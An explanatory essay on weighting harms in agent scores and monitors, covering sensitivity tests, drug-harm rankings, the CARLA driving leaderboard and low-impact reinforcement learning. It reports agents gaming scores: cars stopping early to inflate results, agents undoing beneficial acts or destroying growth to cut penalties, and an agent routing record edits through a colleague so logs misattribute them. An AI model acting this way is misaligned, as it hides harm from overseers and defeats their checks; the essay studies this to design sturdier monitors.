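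Testing one weight at a time also misses the effect of changing several together. Lowering the weight for steps to 58 points and raising the weight for records to 106 puts Q ahead, although neither change would do so alone.

### Other weights that somebody could defend

The next test is to score both runs again with weights from other methods or other people. The migration team already has several sets:

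| Source of the weights | Records | Steps | Money | Compute | Run P | Run Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's swing points | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.170 | 0.180 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.173 | 0.176 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.183 | 0.167 |
| Swing points with 40 for steps | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.189 | 0.144 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.180 |
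| Finance manager | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.130 | 0.288 |

P does better under three sets of weights and Q under three, but the count shouldn't decide between them. The pairwise comparisons add little because they came from rounding the team's own swing points. The row with 40 points for steps is more informative, because the team would get those weights by changing its answer to the one question that checked its swing points.

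The value functions should be tested too. If harm from changed records follows the steepening curve (x/50)², P scores 0.09 and Q scores 0.17. With the flattening curve √(x/50), P scores 0.29 and Q scores 0.24, so the ranking reverses and both runs have to stop. Kujawski points out that testing the weights checks robustness only within one scoring formula. His example is the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, where Sarah Hughes won gold under the official rules but would have come third if the judges' marks had been added up.

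### All weights at once

A computer can also try every possible set of weights, or a large random sample of them:

1. Pick three random numbers between 0 and 1. They cut the line from 0 to 1 into four pieces, and the lengths of the pieces are a random set of weights.
2. Score P and Q with these weights.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often P has the lower score.

P comes out ahead for about 26% of all weight sets. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is accurate to about one percentage point.

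In this case we can check the answer by hand. The possible weight sets form a triangular pyramid, with all the weight on a different deviation at each corner. P is better only at the skipped-steps corner, by 0.5. Q is better by 0.7 at the compute corner, 0.1 at the money corner and 0.18 at the records corner. Along the edge from steps to compute, the runs tie after 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.417 of the distance. Along the edges from steps to money and records, they tie after 0.833 and 0.735. P is therefore better inside a smaller pyramid at the steps corner, which takes up 0.417 × 0.833 × 0.735 = 0.255 of the whole volume.

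Many of these weight sets are absurd, such as those that give nearly all the weight to compute. If the team is sure only of the order (records, steps, money, compute), it can sort the four pieces in each draw and give the longest to records, the next longest to steps, and so on. P is then ahead for about 40% of the sets. The rank-order-centroid weights are the average of these sets, and they also put Q ahead.

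Stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, extends this to any number of options. Its main result is the acceptability index, which *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) defines as the share of possible weights for which an option comes first. P's index is 26% if the team knows nothing about the weights.

This can be read as a 26% chance that P is better, but only if every weight set is equally likely to be the correct one. Salo and Hämäläinen note that the original method doesn't require anyone's preferences, so an option can get a high index from weights that nobody holds. An unsupported option, such as C in the last batch of customer records, always gets an index of zero, even if it is a decent compromise under all weights.

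The index also depends on which options are on the list. In Salo and Hämäläinen's example, where higher scores are better, one option scores 0.7 and 0 on two criteria and another scores 0 and 0.6. Their indices are 54% and 46%. Adding a third option with scores of 0.6 and 0.225 changes the three indices to 31%, 38% and 31%. The second option is now ahead of the first, although neither option's scores have changed.

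### Intervals instead of single numbers

Using random weights discards much of what the team knows. Preference programming uses that knowledge to exclude weights that fall outside the ranges people give or contradict the order they state. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under all the remaining weights. More precise statements later can't change this, so the team can drop a dominated option early.

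The finance manager prices a changed record at $20, and the database's owner prices it at $133. With the team's other rates, run P costs $933 plus ten times the price of a record, and run Q costs $2,267 plus the price of one record. At $20, P costs $1,133 and Q costs $2,287. At $133, P costs $2,267 and Q costs $2,400. Because both costs are linear in the price of a record and P costs less at both ends, it costs less than Q across the whole range. The ranking reverses only if a record is worth more than $148.

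Suppose the owner and the manager also disagree about skipped steps, with prices ranging from $800 to $1,200 per step. If a record is worth $133 and a step $800, Q costs $2,000, which is less than P, so neither run dominates the other. The team then needs a rule for choosing, and one possible rule is to pick the run with the smaller maximum loss relative to the other. P is at most $267 worse than Q, while Q could be $1,553 worse than P, so the team would pick P under this rule.

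P is also ahead for 96% of the price combinations within these two ranges. The order alone gave only 40%, because it allows a compute hour to cost up to $20 and a skipped step to cost as little as $500. Such percentages mean very little without a description of the weights used.

Salo and Hämäläinen have some practical advice about intervals:

- The ranges should all be equally cautious. If one runs from the lowest conceivable price to the highest and another covers only the likely prices, the comparison can be unfair to one of the options.
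- The group should agree on the decision rule in advance, because members may otherwise argue for whichever rule favours the option they want.
- Narrowing a range is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of asking. If choosing P can't lose more than $267, a long meeting about the price of a step isn't worth holding for this comparison alone.

### Ranking, budget and next action

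The tests so far check whether P or Q ranks first, which matters to someone choosing between two agents. A monitor has to determine whether a run exceeds its budget, and that result can stay the same even when changing the weights changes the ranking.

| Result | Share of all weight sets | Share of sets in the team's order |
|---|---|---|
| P ranks ahead of Q | 26% | 40% |
| P stays within the budget of 0.20 | 25% | 70% |
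| Q stays within the budget of 0.20 | 65% | 79% |

P's score is 0.20 + 0.6 × compute − 0.2 × steps, where "compute" and "steps" are the weights given to each. P is within the budget whenever the weight of steps is at least three times that of compute, and the team's ratio is six to one. If the team is confident that skipping all four steps is at least three times as bad as using 100 extra compute hours, it can let P continue without settling anything else about the weights.

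This test holds the budget at 0.20 while the weights change, which can hide a problem. Raising the records weight never pushes P over the budget, because the weights on compute and money shrink at the same time. If the team instead fixes the budget at its dollar equivalent of $2,667 and raises only the price of a record, P exceeds the budget once a record costs more than $173. Before running the test, the team should decide whether the budget is a fixed score or a fixed dollar amount.

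The agent's next action depends only on the harms that differ between the actions available to it. Suppose it can pay $300 for a check that would prevent five wrong records. It should pay if preventing one wrong record is worth more than $60. That value is $133 under the original weights and $143 under the rank-order-centroid weights, so both favour the check, even though they rank P and Q differently. It is only $40 under equal weights and $20 under the finance manager's weights, so neither favours the check. The weight on a skipped step nearly decides the ranking of P and Q, but it doesn't affect this choice because neither action skips a step. Near some values per record, a tiny change in the weights has a large effect, as when options A and B tied at $40 a record and C was unsupported.

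### When equal weights are good enough

If careful weights are this fragile, equal weights might seem just as good. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for them in his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which compared ways of predicting outcomes such as students' grades. Adding up a few standardised predictors with equal weights usually predicted better than experts did, and often about as well as statistically fitted weights, which also pick up the noise in a small sample.

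This works only if there is an outcome to predict, such as a grade, and each predictor has a known direction. It also helps greatly if the predictors rise and fall together, because a student who is strong on one is then usually strong on the others, so most weights rank the students in a similar order.

We can calculate how much this matters for the migration team. Suppose all four deviations vary equally from run to run, and the correlation between every pair is ρ. The correlation between scores with equal weights and scores with the team's weights is then

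√[(ρ + 0.25(1 − ρ)) ÷ (ρ + 0.365(1 − ρ))],

where 0.25 and 0.365 are the sums of the squared weights. If ρ is 0.7, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.98, so the choice of weights hardly matters. If the deviations are unrelated, the correlation is 0.83. If ρ is −0.3, it is only 0.38.

An agent's deviations often conflict in this last way, because it can avoid one by accepting another. It can spend money to protect records, or skip steps to save compute. P and Q differ in this way. The team also has no later outcome, like a grade, to show how many changed records are as bad as a skipped step. Dawes's argument therefore gives the team no reason to accept the $40 per record that equal weights imply.

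### Stated weights and actual influence

The components' correlations and spreads also determine how much each one affects a ranking in practice. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures a component's influence as the share of the variation in the total score that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed.

In one example, a dean weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others 1 each, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total and the other two for under 2% each. Giving all three the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, each has an influence of 0.66, while publications have only 0.23. A researcher could fairly complain that publications now count for about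 a third as much as teaching.

Published rankings have the same problem. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only 9% of the combined influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and income had 33%, yet their influence was almost equal (0.81 and 0.84), because countries that do well on one component tend to do well on all of them. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic". In many of the indices they studied, no set of positive weights would have produced the influence the designers intended. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017) describes the effect of weights in such indices as commonly misunderstood and offers tools for exploring it.

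The same can happen with an agent's score. Suppose extra compute typically varies by 30 hours from run to run, and the number of changed records by half a record. These amounts are 0.3 and 0.01 of their ranges. Multiplying them by their weights, 0.05 and 0.5, gives 0.015 for compute and 0.005 for records. If the two are uncorrelated, compute accounts for nine times as much of the variance in scores as records do, despite having a tenth of the weight.

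I don't think the team should change its weights because of this. If it raised the records weight until records had the most influence, the penalty for changing a record would depend on how rarely agents change one. A rare harm should have little effect on the ranking of ordinary runs and a large effect when it occurs. But the team should avoid describing the score as "half about customer records", because nearly all the differences in score between runs come from compute.

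### A public case: scoring the harms of drugs

One well-documented attempt to add up very different harms comes from British drug policy. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a one-day workshop in which experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and lost relationships, and seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime and economic cost.

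On each criterion, the experts gave the most harmful drug 100 points and a drug half as harmful 50. They then set swing weights, first within each group of harms and later between groups. Among the physical harms to users, they gave a weight of 100 to deaths related to a drug's use, such as those from road accidents or HIV, and 80 to the drug's own lethality.

The final weights add up to 100, and the largest were for economic cost (12.8), injury to others (11.5) and crime (10.2). A drug's own lethality had a weight of 5.1. The weights compare the economic cost of the most costly drug with the lethality of the most lethal one, so the panel didn't necessarily value money above life.

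Alcohol came first with a score of 72, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Nutt and colleagues then tested how far the weights would have to change for another drug to come first. The weight on either kind of mortality would have to rise by more than 15 points before heroin overtook alcohol. For crack to come first, the total weight of harm to users would have to rise from 46% to nearly 70%.

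The published part scores can be used to check that last figure. Rescaled to 100, crack scores about 80 for harm to users and 31 for harm to others, while alcohol scores about 57 and 85. The two drugs tie when harm to users has 69% of the weight. Heroin's second place is much less secure, because by the same calculation crack overtakes it at about 53%.

#### What the critics said

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, raised objections that no test of the weights would have uncovered. The panel mostly scored harm to users per person but harm to others for the whole country, so the total measures neither harm per user nor harm to the country. Tobacco scored 26 and the sedative GHB scored 19, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users.

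They also argued that the harms aren't additive. A substance that causes dependence but no other harm is of little concern, and so is a poison nobody wants to take. But a drug that is both harmful and addictive is far worse than the sum of the two. A wrong record without a backup raises the same problem. Finally, they objected that weights are value judgements, which the public shouldn't have to delegate to scientists. They proposed publishing a table of separate harms, with one row for each drug under each possible policy.

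Nutt replied that the ranking was imperfect but "good enough to be useful", and that officials already reduce each drug's harms to a single point on a scale when they classify it (Medical Xpress, 2011). This is a fair defence of using one number, but it doesn't address the complaint about mixing units.

Expert scores can also be wrong in ways that the weights can't correct. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* (Dubljević, 2018) suggests that early panels rated khat, a stimulant plant, as relatively harmless because the experts had little experience of it. Communities where people regularly chew khat report addiction, oral cancer and financial hardship.

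#### Other panels' weights

Later studies tested what happens when one group's weights replace another's. In *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* (Bonnet, Specka and colleagues, 2020), 101 German addiction doctors rated drugs on five kinds of harm, and a further 36 doctors supplied the weights. A follow-up, *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* (Bonnet, Specka and colleagues, 2022), added ratings and weights from patients in treatment for addiction. The weights differed widely:

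| Kind of harm | European experts | German doctors | German patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, to users | 25.9% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Psychological, to users | 16.0% | 23.5% | 28.3% |
| Social, to users | 11.2% | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| Physical and psychological, to others | 11.6% | 13.0% | 14.1% |
| Social, to others | 35.5% | 18.3% | 12.3% |

The European panel weighted social harm to others almost three times as heavily as the patients did. But when Bonnet and colleagues applied the European weights to the doctors' ratings, and later to the patients' ratings, the order of the drugs stayed largely the same.

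In the doctors' ratings of 30 drugs, crack came first or second on all five kinds of harm, and triptans, which treat migraine, came 29th or 30th on all five. No set of weights can move such drugs far. Nicotine, by contrast, ranked third for physical harm to users but 25th for psychological harm and 24th for social harm. It came 19th overall, but a panel that cared mainly about physical harm would have placed it much higher.

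Q is better than P on compute, money and records, but worse on steps. Their scores are only 0.01 apart, so which one scores better depends on the weights.

The newest panel found a similarly stable order at the top. Broman et al. (2026) had 17 experts score 19 drugs in the United States on 18 criteria, and state that "data cannot provide weights". Fentanyl came first with 90 points, and stayed first even when harm to users had no weight. For the drugs they had in common, the American scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.89 with those of four earlier panels. This agreement is not fully independent confirmation, because the panel started from the British criteria and Phillips, a co-author of the British study, ran the workshop.

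### What to do when the answer is fragile

The team can often report a tie. P and Q both finished within the budget, so the team needs to rank them only if someone has to choose between the agents that produced them.

If the ranking matters, the team should look for a fact that would settle it before debating the weights again. With the other prices unchanged, P and Q tie when a compute hour costs $8.57. At late November 2026 rental prices, an hour on an H100 chip costs less than that and an hour on a B200 costs more. Assuming delay costs nothing, P is therefore better if the agent used an H100, and Q is better if it used a B200, so the team only has to check which chip it used. The team should also check the counts, because one more changed record in run P would produce a tie.

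If no such fact exists, the team can go back to the judgement with the nearest switching point and ask about it differently. It can also look at the two runs directly. If everyone agrees that Q was worse because one of its skipped steps was the backup, the problem is that the score counts all steps equally, and small changes to the weights won't fix that. The team shouldn't keep trying new weights until the preferred run scores better. If it has to pick a single price from a range, the upper end is usually safer for a serious harm, since an underpriced harm can go unnoticed for longer. The other prices must then stay fixed in dollars.

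A monitor can instead use the full agreed price ranges, letting a run continue if its cost is within the budget at every price, stopping it if the cost is over the budget at every price, and referring it to a person if the result depends on the prices. With a record at $20 to $133 and a skipped step at $800 to $1,200, run P costs at most $2,267, which is below the budget of $2,667, so it can continue. Run Q costs between $1,887 and $2,800, which could be over the budget, so someone should look at which two steps the agent skipped.

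## How an agent behaves when it optimises the score

A sensitivity analysis varies the weights on a fixed set of runs. Once an agent plans with the score, the weights also change what it does in the runs, and a weight that was good enough for a report can fail badly.

Suppose a wrongly changed record costs $500, but the score counts it as $133. If the agent changes records only by accident, about one per run, the score understates the harm of a typical run by $367, which will seldom change a decision. Now suppose the agent tries to finish the job as cheaply as possible, and handling a record carelessly saves it $200 of work. It will change 20 records before the budget of 0.20 stops it, saving $4,000 and causing $10,000 of loss. The team's report will still show the run as a success, because the charges come to only $2,667, less than the $4,000 saved.

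The damage depends on the saving as well as on the size of the pricing error. An agent that counts the charge as a cost will change records only if the charge is below $200. A charge of $250 would therefore prevent all of this damage, even though it is only half the true harm.

Even the correct price of $500 a record isn't enough if the agent only has to stay within the budget. It has no reason to leave any of the budget unused, so it would still change five records. It gets the most from the budget by choosing the deviation that saves the most work per dollar charged. Suppose skipping a step saves $600. At the team's prices, a changed record saves $1.50 per dollar charged and a skipped step saves $0.60. If the team corrects the price of a record to $500, a changed record saves only $0.40 per dollar, and the agent starts skipping steps instead. The team should therefore make the agent count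 the score as a cost as well as keep it within the budget, and the team should review all the prices together.

An agent doesn't have to be devious to behave this way. Training by trial and error will eventually lead it to harms that the score penalises lightly. The same will happen if a team tries ten agents and keeps the one that finishes at the lowest cost within the budget.

### A driving benchmark that rewarded stopping

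The best-documented case comes from CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving software. The software's developers found a gap in the scoring themselves and programmed their cars to exploit it.

The first version of the leaderboard had already caused trouble because it didn't penalise slow driving. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) recall in *PlanT 2.0* that cars drove so slowly that pedestrians stopped mattering. Their group's earlier planner matched the expert driver's score while ignoring pedestrians and stop signs and driving unnaturally slowly.

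Version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard added a minimum speed and much harder traffic. The score for a route is the percentage of it that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty that starts at 1. Under the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 35.

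This looks reasonable on a short route. On a long one, the penalty keeps shrinking while the percentage completed can only grow to 100. Suppose a car commits infractions at a constant rate, so that every kilometre multiplies the penalty by the same number I. If the route is L kilometres long and the car completes a fraction x of it, the expected score is roughly

score = 100 · x · I^(xL).

The best stopping point follows in three steps:

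1. Driving slightly further raises x, which increases the score at a relative rate of 1/x.
2. It also brings more infractions, which reduce the score at a relative rate of L · ln(1/I).
3. The score peaks where the two rates are equal, at x = 1 ÷ (L · ln(1/I)).

The best distance, xL, is therefore 1 ÷ ln(1/I) kilometres, however long the route is. If the route is longer than this, the car should stop early.

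In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) calculated the stopping point that maximises the score for their own driving model, TransFuser++. They estimated the per-kilometre infraction multiplier I at 0.43 and the route length L at 10.3 kilometres, so the best stopping point is 1.18 kilometres, or 11.5% of the route. By the formula, a car that stops there scores about 4.2, and one that drives to the end scores about 0.02. Stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907, which corresponds to about two collisions with other vehicles on a route of this length.

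They then tested it on 20 long routes by setting the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres. The figures are averages over three evaluations:

| Training data | Behaviour | Route completed | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | Drives on | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Stops early | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town left out | Drives on | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town left out | Stops early | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

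The scores differ from the product of the two columns before them because CARLA scores each route and then averages the results. Stopping early raised the score more than fivefold in one case and more than threefold in the other, although the car drove no better.

On the official test routes, none of the leading entries completed more than 18.1% of the distance. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a car can also complete very little by getting stuck. In their own tests, an older model completed only 1.42% of the distance without any deliberate stop. But they could hardly have competed without stopping early deliberately, and their entry in the 2024 challenge, which did so, came second on one of the two tracks.

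They proposed multiplying the percentage completed by the average penalty per kilometre instead of the accumulated penalty. At a constant infraction rate, this score rises linearly with distance. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that the model that drove on scored 4.94, with penalties softened to keep the numbers in a similar range. The version that stopped early would score about 2, judging by its average completion and penalty.

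### What the new formula fixed

CARLA chose a different repair. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives each kind of infraction a coefficient c, counts the infractions n, and sets the penalty to

1 ÷ (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …).

If the weighted infractions add up to k per kilometre, the score for completing a fraction x of the route is

score = 100x ÷ (1 + kLx) = 100 ÷ (1/x + kL).

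In the second form, x appears only in 1/x, which falls as the car drives further. The score therefore always rises, whatever the infraction rate. The table compares the two versions for a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route:

| Car stops after | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

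The incentive to continue is weak, though. The second half of the route adds only 1.4 points, assuming the infraction rate stays constant. If the car hit seven vehicles in the second half instead of five, finishing would give it a score of 10.6, less than it would get by stopping halfway. A car that can predict a difficult stretch may therefore still have a reason to stop before it.

The new formula also penalises repeated harm less. In version 2.0, every pedestrian collision halves the score. In version 2.1, the first one halves it, but the tenth lowers it by only 9%. The division removed one loophole but weakened the deterrent against further collisions for a car that is already scoring badly.

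The exchange rates moved as well. In version 2.0, two sets of infractions are equally bad if they shrink the score by the same factor. Since 0.70 raised to the power 1.94 is 0.50, one pedestrian collision was as bad as about 1.9 red lights. In version 2.1 it is as bad as 1.0 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5. The last two columns show how many infractions of each kind equal one pedestrian collision:

| Infraction | Factor, 2.0 | Coefficient, 2.1 | Equal to one pedestrian, 2.0 | Equal to one pedestrian, 2.1 |
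|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The shift in exchange rates may have been an accident. The new coefficients have almost the same effect as the old factors when a car commits a single infraction. One red light, for example, multiplies the score by 1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71, compared with 0.70 before. The CARLA team may have carried over the effect of a first infraction, which would have shifted the exchange rates because the formula had changed. The team says only that the coefficients reflect severity. I doubt that anyone would defend either 1.9 or 2.5 red lights per injured pedestrian on a real street.

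### A single coefficient for all side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, met the same difficulty in a simpler form. They wanted one penalty to discourage every side effect, including those that nobody had thought to list. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's objective as

U = u − μR,

where u is the value of the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ is a coefficient that sets how much impact counts. They recommended capping u and leaving R without a cap, so that no success at the task could be large enough to pay for an enormous impact.

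In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), *Conservative Agency*, the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. The researchers tried different penalty coefficients in small grid worlds. The agents began to cause side effects when the coefficient was low, and never reached the goal when it was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and removed all the agent's other options, so the penalty was larger than the reward. The useful values lay in between, and the researchers used 0.67 as their default.

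A larger test showed how badly one coefficient transfers between tasks. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a grid game in which patterns of cells live, die and spread. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain patterns, or had only to find the exit, while fragile green patterns stood in its way. In some trials, the agent also lost a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting state. Damage is on a scale where 0 is none:

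| Task | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 48% | 0.35 |
| | 1.0 | 42% | 0.21 |
| | 2.0 | 27% | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 0.27 |
| | 1.0 | 70% | 0.19 |
| | 2.0 | 53% | 0.10 |
| Remove patterns amid random growth | 0 | 76% | 0.28 |
| | 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Find the exit | 0 | 64% | 0.62 |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
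| | 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

In the first two tasks, a penalty of 1.0 was a fair compromise. With random growth on the board, the same penalty cut the agent's performance by more than half. In the last task, a penalty of 0.1 nearly stopped the agent from finding the exit and didn't reduce the damage. These agents had no memory and often walked in circles even without a penalty, so a better agent might have done better. Still, tuning the penalty on the first two tasks would not have revealed these problems.

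The agents also found ways to reduce the penalty while doing more harm. With random growth and a penalty of 0.5, disturbance to the randomly growing patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the board close to its starting state. Turner and colleagues describe a similar trick when the penalty compares the world with one where the agent never acted. An agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal, then disposes of it anyway to cancel the impact. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that an agent may get around some measures by building a second agent or persuading a person to act for it. The migration agent could ask a colleague to edit the records, and the log would then show the edits under the colleague's name.

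### Starting high and lowering the penalty

If designers don't know the right coefficient, they can start with one so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes the task. Turner and colleagues suggest that this reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

Lowering the coefficient step by step works only if there is a wide enough range of values between those at which the agent does nothing and those at which it does harm. Armstrong and Levinstein, who described this procedure in earlier work, warn that a designer might lower the coefficient a million times without any effect and then get dangerous behaviour at the next step. There may even be no safe setting, because a powerful system could have a large impact just by people learning that it did something.

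Such a jump can arise in the last batch of customer records, where a weighted sum could select only the two extremes. If the team lowered the price of a record from $133 one dollar at a time, the agent's behaviour would stay the same for over 90 steps. Then, as the price passed $40, the agent would go from changing no records to changing 50.

Naiff and Goel also point out that people may fail to notice that the agent has left the safe zone. Some harm takes a long time to appear, and the agent may foresee it when its overseers don't. The team should at least do the lowering on a copy of the database, where a sudden jump hurts nobody, and check for wrong records with tests the agent hasn't seen.

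A recent method adjusts the coefficient continuously. In Overman and Bayati (2026), *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the designer chooses an acceptable rate of harmful actions instead of a coefficient. After each action, the system updates the coefficient by the rule

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target),

where λ is the coefficient, η is the size of the adjustment, and the loss is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one. With a target of 5% and η set to 1, each harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05. The coefficient therefore holds steady when one action in 20 does harm.

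Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below the target, provided that a high enough coefficient makes the agent fall back on a safe default. This solves the problem of choosing the coefficient, but the system adjusts it only after harm has happened and somebody has noticed. The method therefore suits minor harms, such as misspelt addresses, much better than serious ones, such as lost databases.

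### Training agents on limits instead of prices

Other designs rely less on having the right price, and they are easiest to compare on one case. Suppose 20 records are at risk in every run, protecting a record takes $200 of work, and each wrong record does $500 of harm. The team still believes the harm is $133 per record, and there is no overall budget.

| Rule | Records changed | Cost of extra work | True harm |
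|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum at $133 a record | 20 | $0 | $10,000 |
| At most five records, then lowest cost | 5 | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| Fewest records, then lowest cost | 0 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Five records on average, with a self-adjusting price | 20 in one run out of four, otherwise 0 | $3,000 on average | $2,500 on average |
| Any result from zero to five records | 0 to 5 | $3,000 to $4,000 | $0 to $2,500 |

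The last four rules avoid most of the harm because none of them uses the $133. Each depends on another choice by the team, and each fails in a different way.

#### Thresholds

The second rule in the table is a threshold. The agent first reduces the number of changed records to an acceptable level, then minimises only cost. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe the general idea as securing a certain amount of alignment before maximising performance. Vamplew and colleagues tested such agents in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), which examines several non-linear ways of choosing between the task and its impact.

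An agent that optimises the score will normally use its whole allowance. Changing five records saves $1,000 of work and carries no penalty, so the agent changes five. The team should set the threshold at a number it would accept in every run, rather than the highest number it could withstand.

Thresholds are also hard to learn. Many learning methods estimate, for each situation, how much reward or harm will follow. Suppose the limit is five changed records and the agent has already changed three. If it compares its forecast for the rest of the run with the original limit, it may accept five more and end up with eight. The correct limit at that point is two, so the agent needs a different threshold in each situation. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) demonstrates a class of cases in which such methods fail. It proposes adjusting the agent's behaviour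 directly rather than through these estimates, and tests this on three small problems.

#### Strict priority

The third rule in the table is a strict priority order, with changed records first and cost second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed learning algorithms for this kind of ordering in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that the algorithms converge to the right behaviour and used them to impose safety limits on an agent.

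Strict priority does best in the table, but only because protecting a record is cheap. If it cost $2,000 per record, the agent would spend $40,000 to prevent $10,000 of harm. Exact ties are also rare, as with finished runs, so cost would hardly ever affect the choice. The designer can treat near-ties as ties, but someone then has to decide how close two options must be to count as tied, which makes the rule a kind of threshold.

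#### A price that adjusts itself

Constrained training sets a limit on average harm and adjusts the penalty per unit of harm, known as the multiplier, during training. Ramirez and colleagues recommended this approach for requirements that developers won't negotiate. After each batch of runs, the training process raises the multiplier if harm was above the limit and lowers it if harm was below. Overman and Bayati's method uses the same kind of update. When the multiplier settles, it is the limit's shadow price.

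It doesn't always settle. Suppose the limit is five records, the price starts at $133, and it moves by $10 for every record above or below the limit:

1. At $133, protecting a record costs more than it saves the agent, so the agent changes all 20. The price rises by $150 to $283.
2. At $283, the agent changes none. The price falls by $50 to $233, and after another clean run to $183.
3. At $183, which is below the $200 saving, the agent changes all 20 again, and the price jumps to $333.
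4. The price then falls to $283, $233 and $183, and the cycle repeats.

The agent meets the limit of five changed records per run on average, by changing 20 records in one run out of four and none in the other three. Smaller adjustments to the penalty would slow this cycle but not end it, because no penalty gives the agent a reason to change exactly five records. It can only reach the average by mixing the two extremes, as in the coin flip between A and B. A team that wants to limit the changes in every run has to apply the limit to runs individually.

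#### Acceptable ranges

The last design gives the agent a range for each deviation and treats every result within the ranges as equally good. Unlike with a threshold, the agent stops optimising once its results are within them. It has no reason to push records up to five to save a little more money, so it has less reason to search for harms that the score weights too lightly.

Older proposals contain parts of this idea. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to cap the task's value low enough that the agent could get close to the cap without much difficulty. In SafeLife, the agent may leave a test level after doing half of its task, so it can skip the parts that would require damage.

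An agent that aims for ranges can miss easy improvements. If it is satisfied with any number from zero to five, it won't make even a small effort to reach zero. It may also find that no plan fits all the ranges, and then it should stop and ask. The designer also has to define "aiming for" a range, because an agent that maximises its probability of staying inside is optimising again and might take drastic steps to raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%.

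For the migration team, I would combine a firm limit on records in each run with a penalty for each record below that limit. The penalty gives the agent a reason not to use the whole allowance. If the penalty is too low, the agent will go up to the limit but no further.

### Keeping the weights up to date

An agent that optimises the score keeps testing its prices, so the team has to go on checking them after the first migration.

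The monitor should log the raw deviations (hours, dollars, skipped steps and changed records) as well as the score, so that the team can rescore old runs when the weights change. CARLA's results file is a good example, since it lists each infraction and its location next to the scores. For a changed record, the monitor should also record whether a backup existed and how much work the change saved, because an unusually large saving is the first sign of a harm whose weight is too low.

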